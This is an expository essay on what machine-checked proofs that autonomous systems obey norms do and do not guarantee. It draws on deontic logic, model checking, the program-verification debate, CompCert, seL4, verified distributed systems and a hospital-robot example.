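# What a proof of normative compliance does and does not establish about real machine behavior

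## What a proof of normative compliance says

A proof of normative compliance is a machine-checked argument that a system, as described and under stated assumptions, never breaks a stated set of norms. A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, such as a clause of an ethical code, a right-of-way rule or a company policy. Such proofs belong to formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify and verify software. Researchers have written them for robots, pilotless aircraft, cars and, more recently, programs built on language models.

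Testing provides enough evidence for many engineered products, but *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is not enough for robots that make their own decisions in the physical world. A test run samples only some of the situations a machine may meet, and a fatal one may be among those nobody tried. A proof covers all of them, but only for a description of the machine. The machine itself consists of motors, sensors and compiled code, and it operates in a building with people in it.

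### Norms as formulas

The usual notation for norms comes from deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. One operator is enough to define the others. If O p means "it is obligatory that p", then p is forbidden when O not-p holds and permitted when O not-p does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back at least to Ockham. Some systems add a two-place operator for obligations that hold only in a given context; *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) uses one to formalise Kant's moral rule.

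Obligation resembles necessity in most of its logic, except that an obligation can go unmet, whereas whatever is necessary is true. So a proof that "the robot ought to stay out of room 12" does not establish that the robot stays out. That also requires showing that the program takes only permitted actions, which deontic logic alone cannot do.

Many projects state the norm directly as a condition on behavior over time. They use temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". "Never enter an occupied room" becomes "always, if the room is occupied, the robot does not enter it".

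### Theorem proving and model checking

In theorem proving, a computer uses fixed rules of inference to derive a statement from axioms or to check someone else's derivation. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) gives a small example. It expresses an ethical code for several agents in standard deontic logic, translates it into a form that the automatic prover Hyper can handle, and uses Hyper to prove that a desired outcome is guaranteed if the code is operative. The "if" clause contains the whole relation between the code and what the agents do.

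In model checking, an engineer supplies a property and a model with finitely many states, and a tool exhaustively searches the states for a violation of the property. Katoen (2007), in *Introduction Lecture #1 of Model Checking*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Three processes run side by side and share a number x, which starts at 0. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, a second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 whenever x equals 200. The property to check is that x always stays between 0 and 200.

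The model checker finds that x can fall below 0, although the program appears to prevent this. Suppose x has just reached 200. The subtracting process tests whether x is above 0 and finds that it is. Before it subtracts, the resetting process finds that x equals 200 and sets it to 0. The first process then subtracts 1, leaving x at −1. The checker returns this sequence of steps as a counterexample. Katoen fixes the problem by making each test and its update a single indivisible step, so that no other process can change x between them.

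An ordinary test could easily miss that bug, because it depends on awkward timing. To repair it in the model, the engineer only has to declare the operation indivisible, but whether it is indivisible on a real processor depends on the hardware and the compiler, and searching the model does not test that. Katoen warns that model-based verification is only as good as the model, and he calls testing an essential complement because model checking examines models and not the finished product.

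### Agents with readable reasons, and filters

Neither technique works well on a program whose reasons for acting nobody can read. Much of the work on machine ethics has therefore used BDI agents, programs that choose actions by applying explicit rules to their beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in the program's store of information, a desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give a sample rule: if the goal is to eat, and the beliefs include having money and not having food, then go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that eating has taken place.

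Their method narrows one of the gaps Katoen describes by checking the agent program itself rather than a separate model of it. They run the program on a modified Java virtual machine that explores every possible execution, with every combination of incoming sensor reports. They used this method to check an agent for a pilotless aircraft against three provisions of the British Rules of the Air. One provision requires aircraft approaching head-on, with danger of collision, to alter course to the right. The verified formula reads: always, if the agent believes an object is approaching, the agent believes its direction is to the right.

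Both halves of that formula are about beliefs, so an aircraft with a faulty heading sensor could turn left and still satisfy it. Fisher and his co-authors acknowledge this. They argue that no model of the real world is ever precise, so verification should show that the agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous. Whether its beliefs are accurate requires separate analysis.

Verified agents can also rank bad options. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), earlier work by Dennis and colleagues shows that an agent can provably select the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes how such an agent works. It holds an ordered list of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, and picks the action that violates them least. But the agent relies on an outside source to identify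 which principles each action violates, and a proof about how it chooses doesn't establish that this information is correct. The most ethical plan available can also still be harmful if the alternatives are worse.

When the decision-making component is opaque, engineers can put an action filter in front of it that permits, blocks or ranks the actions it proposes. Its names include governor, ethical layer and shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a runtime mechanism that treats the existing controller as a black box and overrides it only when a violation of the specification would otherwise be certain. The proof is then about the filter and need not mention how the controller was trained. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) notes that someone must provide the shield with at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states.

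### If A, then N

All these results have the form that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) describe in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behavior satisfies certain requirements. If A stands for the assumptions and N for the requirements, which here are the norms, the theorem is "A implies N".

Fisher and colleagues' example of a robot searching for earthquake survivors shows how much a proof's conclusion depends on A. With no assumption about the robot's sensors, the team verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under rubble. If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work, a stronger theorem follows, that the robot finds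 the person or the area really is empty. The program is the same in both cases, so the stronger result comes entirely from the stronger A.

Russell and colleagues point out that a verified agent can still go wrong in two ways. A may be false in the real world, so that the behavior violates N, or the behavior may satisfy N but still be highly undesirable to people. Their example of the second is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its dirt container onto the floor, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

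Engineers call this the difference between verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, which here is the formal statement of the norms. Validation means checking that the specification is the right one. A proof of normative compliance is a form of verification.

### Premises and meanings

Suppose the makers of a hotel cleaning robot have proved that it never enters a room marked occupied. That proof depends on four things.

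The world model is the formal description of the environment and of what actions do in it. Here it might contain rooms, doors, guests who are in or out, and a "stop" action after which the robot stands still. If guests in the model come and go only between the robot's checks, the theorem does not cover a real guest who slips in after the check.

Grounding is the link between a symbol in the proof and the thing it stands for. The system has to derive the symbol "occupied" from some source, such as a motion sensor with a threshold. Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into the yes-or-no propositions a logic can use. A room where a guest is asleep under a duvet may count as "not occupied" under one of them.

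The logic supplies the rules of inference and fixes what "obligatory" amounts to. The specification is the norm as somebody wrote it down.

These do not all fail in the same way. The world model and the grounding are premises of the proof, so they are claims about the world that can be true or false. Another premise, usually unstated, is that the code running on the actual hardware does what the verified text describes. Whether anyone can prove this about a program is an old dispute. A sensor log or a bench test can show any of these premises to be false. The logic and the specification define what "the robot complies" means, and they can be wrong even when every premise is true.

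The proof also depends on the logic it uses. Suppose the hotel has two rules, one to clean every room by noon and one never to enter an occupied room, and a guest in room 12 sleeps until one. Even if the sensor is right and the code is faithful, the robot is obliged both to enter room 12 and not to enter it. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that excludes such conflicts, so within it the two obligations contradict each other. Classical inference can derive any statement from a contradiction, including that the robot complies. A logic that accommodates conflicting obligations would not allow that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each of the standard system's distinctively deontic principles as contestable, and the system also has well-known paradoxes.

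*Automated Kantian Ethics* offers some evidence that the choice matters in practice. It writes down properties that Kantian ethics ought to have and uses the theorem prover Isabelle to look for proofs or countermodels. Its formalisation did better on these tests than two earlier formalisations of the same ethics. So there are at least three formal versions of Kantian ethics, they differ, and a proof of "compliance with Kantian ethics" would mean something different under each.

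Errors in a specification are harder to notice. The head-on rule for aircraft includes the condition "and there is danger of collision", which the verified formula omits. The sensor unit's alert may already cover this condition. If not, the formula requires a right turn in cases where the rule doesn't, which is probably harmless. Either way, the proof could not have revealed the difference. The same problem arises with rules that classify actions. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a notation from the verification literature for stating that a given action counts as violating a given principle. A model checker takes that classification as given by whoever wrote the formula.

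### What the proof buys

Despite the four dependencies, the proof guarantees something definite, and elementary probability is enough to show what it is.

Suppose "A implies N" is proved. Then a run in which the machine breaks N must be a run in which A fails, because if A had held, N would have held too. The violations are a subset of the failures of A, and a subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it. Suppose also that A is a conjunction of parts A₁ to Aₖ: the sensor works, the motors obey, the code is faithful, and so on. A fails only if at least one part fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Hence:

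P(N violated) ≤ P(A fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₖ fails)

The parts need not be independent. If one power cut disables both the sensor and the brake, the sum counts that event twice and so overstates the risk of failure.

This is a case of a general theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) reports that Suppes showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the ceiling is 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises it to 4/11. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, the ceiling cannot be lowered, because some assignment of probabilities reaches it. Unneeded premises raise the ceiling unnecessarily. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, dropping one lowers it from 9/11 to 5/11. Anyone who publishes a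 proof of compliance would therefore do well to list exactly the assumptions it uses.

Suppose the hotel's sensor misses 1 occupied room in 200, and the robot checks 40 occupied rooms a day and enters every room it finds unmarked. On average it will enter 40/200 = 0.2 occupied rooms a day, or about one every five days. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the makers proved only that the robot never enters a room *marked* occupied, and these rooms were unmarked. If they had proved the stronger theorem that the robot never enters an occupied room provided the sensor marks every one, that theorem would also still hold, but its premise would fail about once every five days.

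For a single day, the bound gives a chance of at most 20% that the robot walks in on somebody. If the misses are independent, the exact figure is about 18%. Over thirty days the daily bounds add up to 6, which is useless as a ceiling on a probability. Assuming independence again, the chance of a month without an incident is about 1 in 400. In a proof, "never" covers only runs in which A holds, and the proof does not establish how long such runs last in a given hotel.

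Before the proof, any bug in the decision program might have sent the robot through the wrong door, but now only a failure in some part of A can. If the motors ignore a stop command once in 10,000 occupied rooms, that adds 0.004 failures a day to the sensor's 0.2, so the next month of engineering should go to the sensor. The makers have to measure these rates under the conditions in which the robot will work, because a miss rate from an empty test corridor may be badly off in a full hotel in August.

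Engineers can also check the premises while the machine runs, using a runtime monitor, a program that observes the deployed system and reports when a rule or an environment assumption is broken. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that verification before deployment does not in general guarantee error-free running, because nobody can discharge assumptions about an environment until that environment is fixed. They also verify the monitor itself, to ensure that its alarms correspond to real breaches. A single monitor for everything in A is hard to build, so *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits the assumptions into parts that the available monitors can check, much as the sum above splits the risk. Some premises will still be hard to monitor. The hotel robot's sensor cannot report the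 guests it fails to detect, so a monitor would need another source of data, such as the door locks.

### Why no bound covers a wrong specification

Suppose the invented robot now has a perfect sensor, motors that carry out every command, and code that matches the model. A never fails, and the robot never enters an occupied room. But no norm covers blocking doorways, and while the robot waits, it parks across the doorway of the next room on its list, trapping the guest inside.

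Let G stand for what the hotel wanted, which was roughly that guests should be able to use their rooms in peace. If G fails, then either N fails as well, or N holds and G fails anyway. So:

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails) + P(N holds and G fails)

The proof justifies using P(A fails) in that line as an upper bound on the probability that N is violated. It does not bound the other term, because G does not appear in the proof. The theorem therefore allows that term to be anything from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 for the vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt, and neither better sensors nor a second proof of the same N will reduce it.

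It is sometimes worth writing G as a formula too and proving that N implies G, but G then becomes the new specification, and the same doubt applies to it. Russell and colleagues argue that, in general, "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal statement, so there is nothing to prove the specification against. They add that people who verify software commonly find correct specifications harder to write than correct code.

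The remaining step is validation, which Charisi and colleagues describe as confirming that the finished system behaves as intended in its target environment, by the standards of regulators, customers and users. If the hotel watched the robot for a few weeks, it would probably notice the blocked doorways and could estimate how often they occur. That estimate would be based only on those weeks and would include only what the observers thought to count as a problem.

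## Proved-correct compilers and distributed software

Philosophers and computer scientists argued for decades about whether a proof about a program's text can guarantee anything about the machine that runs it. More recently they have also had large verified programs to examine: compilers, an operating-system kernel, and services that keep copies of data on several machines. None of these follows an ethical code, but they are relevant here because outsiders have tested some of them hard and published where the faults lay.

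### The dispute over program proofs

*Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012), a reading list on the dispute, opens with Tony Hoare's ambition for program proofs, which started it. Hoare, who devised one of the standard methods for proving programs correct, called programming an exact science and held that one can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program, in any given environment, from its text. He wrote that once the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware had been established with mathematical certainty, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

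De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the comparison between program verification and mathematical proof. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through discussion and use, rather than by checking a long chain of formal steps. Colleagues try to break a proof sketched on a blackboard, referees read it, and other people restate it and use it in their own work. Mistakes still get through. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician, Heawood, found the flaw without formal logic. A program verification gets no such scrutiny, because it is long and shallow and nobody wants to read it. It also has no necessary connection to the verification of any other program, so no community of readers can form around it.

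In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line package into an automatic verifier and returns some hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program agrees with its specification, but not how dependable it is or what happens when it exceeds its limits. They did not expect anyone to face this problem, because they argued that real programs are complex and imperfect, so the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

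De Millo and colleagues were wrong about that, as the systems described below show. They assumed that a proof can convince only the people who read it. In practice, a fairly small program checks each step, and anyone who doubts the result can run it again. People need to read closely only the statement of the theorem and the checking program, and those do get used, criticised and reused in the way that De Millo and colleagues described for mathematics. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to them later in 1979, is harsher in a retrospective note on his *Letter to the Editor*. He says they offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic view that only naive proponents held, though he admits there were quite a few of those.

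Two of their other points have held up better. The first is that a requirement begins as an informal wish and a program is a formal object, so someone has to translate one into the other, and that step is informal. The second is that agreement between a program and its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. When a program fails during development, engineers often change the specification in light of the program, or the reverse, and after that the two are no longer independent checks on each other.

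On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that there is no reason to think a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The designers of such a system first form a simplified model of the world, containing the things they consider relevant, and write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof then shows that any system obeying the program satisfies the specification. It does not show that the model fits the world, and designers who left the moon out of the model would have left it out of the specification as well. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

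Smith's smallest example is a factoring program. Its specification requires that, given a number C, the program produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds the condition that neither answer may be 1, proves the new version correct, and gets −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications, but neither returns the factors the programmer expected. Smith grants that constructing a proof often exposes such mistakes, because it forces people to write out their model in full.

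For most products, the list of requirements has no obvious end. Smith imagines a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but doesn't forbid the refrigerator from flinging projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. The contract may also be too strict, since a customer could put a running toaster inside and complain that the temperature is out of range. People who read contracts use common sense to fill such gaps.

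Smith's argument limits the usefulness of the probability bound in the previous section. To prove that the station raises the alarm only for missiles, a team would need the premise that only missiles return echoes of that kind. Writing down this premise might have led somebody to think of the moon, but a team that didn't would have assigned the premise a small chance of failure and published a reassuring but mistaken total. Testing on a simulator would not have revealed the mistake because, as Smith points out, engineers build simulators from the same sort of model. He puts more trust in long use in the actual setting, which is how most programs come to be accepted.

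### Fetzer's claim and the replies to it

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than either. *Program Verification* (Fetzer 1988) distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about. A program, in his sense, is a causal model of such a structure. When loaded into a machine, it makes some physical states bring about others. We learn what causes what in a physical object by observing it, and observation does not give the certainty of deduction. Fetzer concluded that verification, as a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, is "not even a theoretical possibility".

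The response was angry. In a letter to the journal titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, complained that Fetzer wrongly took the purpose of verification to be an absolute guarantee. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, treats verification as applied mathematics. He says one can prove that a control program makes airplanes land safely, but only from assumptions about the sensors, the pilots and the communications. Lawrence Paulson, a verification researcher who also wrote to the journal at the time, compares verification to physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). Physicists prove theorems about models they know are imperfect, and people use those models to land on the moon. Paulson says Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that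 verification lets us abandon testing.

None of these critics denies that the guarantee depends on premises about the machine. They object that Fetzer attacked a position nobody held. Hoare's remarks and Lamport's admission about naive proponents make that objection a little hard to accept in full, but it seems fair as a description of what working verifiers believed by 1989.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, also gives a short logical refutation of the word "impossible". Verifying a program means comparing it with some specification. If that specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, even if "program" means something executing on hardware. Such a specification has no practical use, and Ladkin adds that people have to check the specification as well. The counterexample mainly shows how Fetzer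 should have worded his claim: if a specification could be false of some machine, no proof establishes that a given machine meets it without a premise about that machine. Reiner Hähnle's *Program and Code* reserves "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that creates signals in a device. In these terms, proofs are about programs, and applying their conclusions to code requires a further premise.

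Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who also works on robots that act only when there is a proof that the action is permissible, gave a more ambitious reply in *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015). He accepts Fetzer's point that physical causation is messy and unreliable, but argues that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He compares Fetzer to someone who uses modus tollens (the rule that lets us infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q") to argue that modus tollens is invalid.

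One version of the charge is that Fetzer expects readers to accept the conclusion of a deductive argument, even though the person or computer that checks the argument is a physical system that can make mistakes. If dependence on a fallible physical process ruins a proof about programs, it also ruins Fetzer's argument and every proof in mathematics.

On this reading, the reply succeeds against the idea that physical fallibility makes proof worthless, but it does not answer a narrower version of Fetzer's claim. In this version, premises about physical machines are known by observation, and a proof that uses them can be no more certain than they are. When a laptop checks a proof of the four-color theorem, the theorem is about maps, and a fault in the laptop affects only how confident we should be in it. By contrast, "The brake will engage when the program issues the command" is about a brake,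 and even a reasoner who never made a mistake would need information about that brake that someone had obtained by observation. Bringsjord's concession about causation suggests that he would not dispute this narrower claim.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the premises fail. They may hardly ever fail, or fail so often that the proof makes no difference. Only the record of real verified software can help determine how often they fail.

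### CompCert and the random tests

A compiler translates a program's source text into instructions that a processor can execute. A bug in the compiler may turn a correct program into a faulty one, and then a proof about the source text does not guarantee how the compiled program behaves. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria developed CompCert, a compiler for most of the programming language C. Its correctness theorem is roughly that if CompCert produces output, and the source program has a defined meaning in C, then the output does only what the source program allows.

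The theorem guarantees nothing about a program that performs an operation C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also guarantees nothing when the compiler rejects a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, much like Ladkin's trivial specification. This is harmless for compilers because users would quickly notice.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, describes an unusually thorough attempt to break such software. The team wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs without undefined operations. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. Since each program has only one right answer, any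 disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong, and nobody has to work out the answer by hand.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 previously unknown bugs were reported to compiler developers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two best-known open-source C compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

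That includes CompCert. Its first miscompilations came from the front end, the part that reads the source text, which the proof did not yet fully cover. A later problem was closer to the proof itself. Some instructions on the PowerPC processor contain a number that has to fit into 16 bits, and CompCert's formal model of the processor omitted this limit. CompCert therefore generated instructions with numbers that were too large, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. The theorem was true of a processor slightly more generous than any that exists. (Proofs about neural networks can run into the same trouble if they assume exact arithmetic and the processor rounds.)

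Leroy's group extended the proof to more of CompCert's front end. Yang's team then spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no miscompilations. They found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, although they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

The contrast with GCC and LLVM is limited evidence that the proof prevented bugs, because those compilers are far larger and perform many more optimisations, so one would expect more bugs in them with or without a proof. A comparison within CompCert is more persuasive, since Csmith tested all of it and the miscompilations came from the part without a proof. Csmith generates only part of the C language, and even six years of processor time cannot rule out remaining bugs, but the same kind of testing had found hundreds of errors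 in other compilers.

The testers never found a case where CompCert's theorem was false. When CompCert went wrong, either the theorem didn't apply to the part at fault or it described a slightly different processor. Paulson says the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code, but that is slightly too strong, because in the PowerPC case a stage that the proof covered produced the bad instructions.

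### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system consists of several computers that cooperate by sending each other messages, for example to keep identical copies of a database. Such systems are very hard to test because whether a fault appears may depend on which message arrives first and which machine crashes in between. Katoen's counter, similarly, fell below zero only when three processes took turns in a particular order. By the mid-2010s, several research groups had written distributed systems with machine-checked proofs.

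In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers and some that gave clients wrong results.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what the study calls the shim layer, the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. The proofs assumed that this layer behaved correctly. A proof might assume, for instance, that whatever the system saved to disk before a crash is readable afterwards, and the shim has to make that true. Three bugs were in the specifications, so the theorems held but did not guarantee what a user would have wanted. Two were in the verification tools and could lead people to believe that a check had succeeded when it had not.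 The team found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the machines stay in agreement. The proofs covered these protocols, which are also the part of a distributed system that people find hardest to get right.

The three specification bugs are the kind of fault Smith described. The two bugs in the tools are a kind that De Millo and colleagues set aside when they asked readers to suppose that the message "VERIFIED" was not itself a malfunction.

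The eleven bugs in the shim layer fit Fetzer's argument only in part. In each case a premise about the verified program's surroundings was false, as he would have expected. But those surroundings were software, which someone could also specify and prove things about, and no chip had failed. Fonseca's team used code review and testing, though, which would be unlikely to reveal a chip that fails after two years in a hot server room. The study is therefore good evidence about software faults but very little evidence about hardware.

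The study also doesn't measure how often an operator would see these systems fail. All three were research prototypes, and a company that ran one for years would probably have repaired much of the shim. The study does give a good idea of where to test. The team built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Without a proof, a tester has no such reason to concentrate on one part of the program.

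### The assumptions behind seL4

The verified systems in that study ran on unverified operating systems. The kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, controls which program may use which memory, and a mistake there can undermine everything that runs above it. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C in a small kernel do only what an abstract specification permits. The verified code therefore never reads through an invalid pointer or writes past the end of a buffer, two errors that attackers commonly exploit.

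The proof came to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C, and took about twenty person-years, including the work on tools. Isabelle, the theorem prover the team used, checks it. De Millo and colleagues had described an imaginary scene in which the ratio was about 67. They overestimated the length, but they were right that nobody would want to read such a proof and that it would be expensive. Few organisations will spend twenty person-years on a program of this size, and anyone who changes the code has to repair the proof.

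Klein's team explicitly stated the assumptions behind their 2009 proof. They assumed that the compiler is correct, that the hardware works, that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that two unproved parts of the kernel are correct: its startup code and about 600 lines of assembly language, which addresses the processor directly. These assumptions are the A in "A implies N".

Such a list can get shorter. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein proved that the compiled kernel for one type of ARM processor matched the meaning of its C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler for that version. Somebody could do the same for the assembly code and the startup code. Proof can't go as far with hardware. A team can prove that a chip's design is correct, because a design is a text. But a particular chip on a particular circuit board is an object, and people have to measure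 it to find out whether it behaves according to its design, so Fetzer's point applies here without exaggeration.

Paulson asked Klein what is left to test in a kernel with a complete functional proof. Klein's team tests the code that the proof assumes is correct and the kernel configurations it doesn't cover. They test performance, timing, and how the kernel works with libraries. They also test verified code to validate that the interface it offers other programs is the one they intended. For other products, Paulson also lists overheating and attacks that lower the supply voltage as things to test.

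Paulson doesn't conclude from this that testing could replace the proof. An experienced driver can judge fairly well from a half-hour drive how a car would cope with a steep hill, but software does not allow this kind of inference. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

On this record, the proofs removed from the parts they covered whole classes of error that are common in similar software, such as faulty optimisations and protocol mistakes. The faults that people found were concentrated in unproved code, the interface with the outside world, processor models and specifications. The sample is small, and leading specialists built every system in it. It is still enough to reject the idea that a verified program needs no further checking, and also Fetzer's pessimism, if he meant that proofs have little practical use.

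### Why compilers are a favorable case

The bugs discussed so far are departures from a specification, and counting them may miss the most harmful failures. Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A blog post by egdaylight pairs her column with Smith's paper because she also says that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Her column doesn't contradict the letter, since one can think that Fetzer misdescribed verification and that most accidents have causes verification doesn't address.

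The requirements for a compiler are unusually well specified. An international standard defines what a C program means, and the manufacturer's manual describes what a processor's instructions do. Both documents are long and imperfect. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specification of any reasonable compiler fills volumes and that nobody believes it to be complete, and the missing 16-bit limit in CompCert's processor model shows that experts can get a detail wrong. But the documents change slowly and a very large number of programmers rely on them, so many of their errors come to light.

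De Millo and colleagues contrasted algorithms, whose specifications stay the same for decades and serve everybody, with working systems, whose specifications apply to only one organisation and may change from day to day. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A compiler is closer to the algorithms, while a hospital's code of conduct or an airline's refund policy is closer to the payroll.

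A compiler also takes in text and puts out text, so it needs no sensor to check whether the "x" in "x + 1" is really an x. Smith's gap between model and world hardly arises until the compiled instructions reach a chip, and chips are among the most regular objects people make. The hotel robot faces that gap every time it has to determine whether a room is occupied.

Even the test that found the remaining faults depended on C's settled specification. Csmith generates programs that should produce the same output under every C compiler, so a difference in output exposes an error without a human judge. If two hospital robots, each verified against its own formal version of one ethical code, disagreed about whether to wake a patient for medication, somebody would have to decide which robot was wrong, and the code might permit both choices.

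## Hospital robots that act only on a proof of permissibility

A hospital has no equivalent of the C standard for how its staff should treat patients, so anyone who wants to prove that a nursing robot behaves well must first choose a code of conduct for it. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that people choose both the code and a deontic logic. The robots would then perform only actions that a computer can prove permissible under that code in that logic.

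Ethicists write the ethical code in English, and someone translates it into formulas. Engineers add general truths about time, events and actions, and facts about the site, such as the hospital's floor plan. Before a robot takes any meaningful action, a theorem prover must prove from all of this that the action is at least permissible. The finished system should ensure that robots take only permissible actions and perform every relevant obligatory action, apart from ties and conflicts. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favor any ethical theory, and would let overseers combine several, for example by using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

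If the prover cannot settle a question, the robot suspends its action and people take over. These people have to be able to follow the reasoning, so the method calls for proofs in natural deduction, where one makes an assumption and sees what follows, much as mathematicians do. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that hardly anyone can read.

### Trust by proof and trust by trial

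One argument for this method is that ethicists already state their theories in sentences and reason about them with logic, as any bioethics textbook shows. Another is that logic has been successful in computer science. The most important argument here is about trust.

Bringsjord and colleagues see only two candidate ways to establish that software deserves trust. The inductive approach is to run it on test cases and trust it if it does well on case after case. The deductive approach is to look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Inductive reasoning can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a robot can pass every trial and still harm someone later.

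A valid proof cannot fail in that way, but Fetzer's argument implies that the hospital must still rely on induction. The proof in the worked example depends on the premise that the robots do what they ought to do, and the hospital could accept that premise only because the robots had done so in trials.

### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example is set in 2020, then fourteen years away. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in severe pain that only a very costly drug controls.

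Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can end H1's life support without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 can delay H2's pain relief to save the hospital money. Four codes are candidates for governing the robots. J and J* are harsh utilitarian codes, and O and O* are closer to common sense. J* includes J and O* includes O, and each starred code adds a rule for the other robot.

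| Code | R1 and life support | R2 and pain relief | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ought to end it | no rule | no |
| O | no rule | ought not to delay it | no |
| J* | ought to end it | ought to delay it | no |
| O* | ought not to end it | ought not to delay it | yes |

The robots' logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. Standard deontic logic can express only that something ought to be the case, but Horty's logic can also express that a particular agent ought to bring it about. Ought(R1, P) means "R1 ought to see to it that P", and Does(R1, P) means "R1 sees to it that P".

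Bringsjord and colleagues then rank the four combinations of behavior. The best outcome, (+!!), occurs if R1 maintains life support and R2 gives the drug on time. If R1 maintains life support but R2 withholds the drug, the outcome is (−). If R1 ends life support, the outcome is (−!) when R2 gives the drug and (−!!), the worst, when R2 withholds it.

For each code, they ask the prover whether (+!!) follows from it. Under O*, the derivation is short:

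1. O* includes O, so Ought(R2, no delay).
2. O* adds Ought(R1, life support continues).
3. Both robots do what they ought to do, so Does(R2, no delay) and Does(R1, life support continues).
4. By the ranking, the outcome is (+!!).

Under O, the argument stops because nothing follows about R1. J and J* demand the wrong behavior.

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude from these four answers that the hospital can obtain the best result only if O* is operative. This is slightly too strong, because "no" means only that the outcome doesn't follow from the code. Under O, R1 may well leave the life support on, and then the best outcome occurs even though no code guaranteed it.

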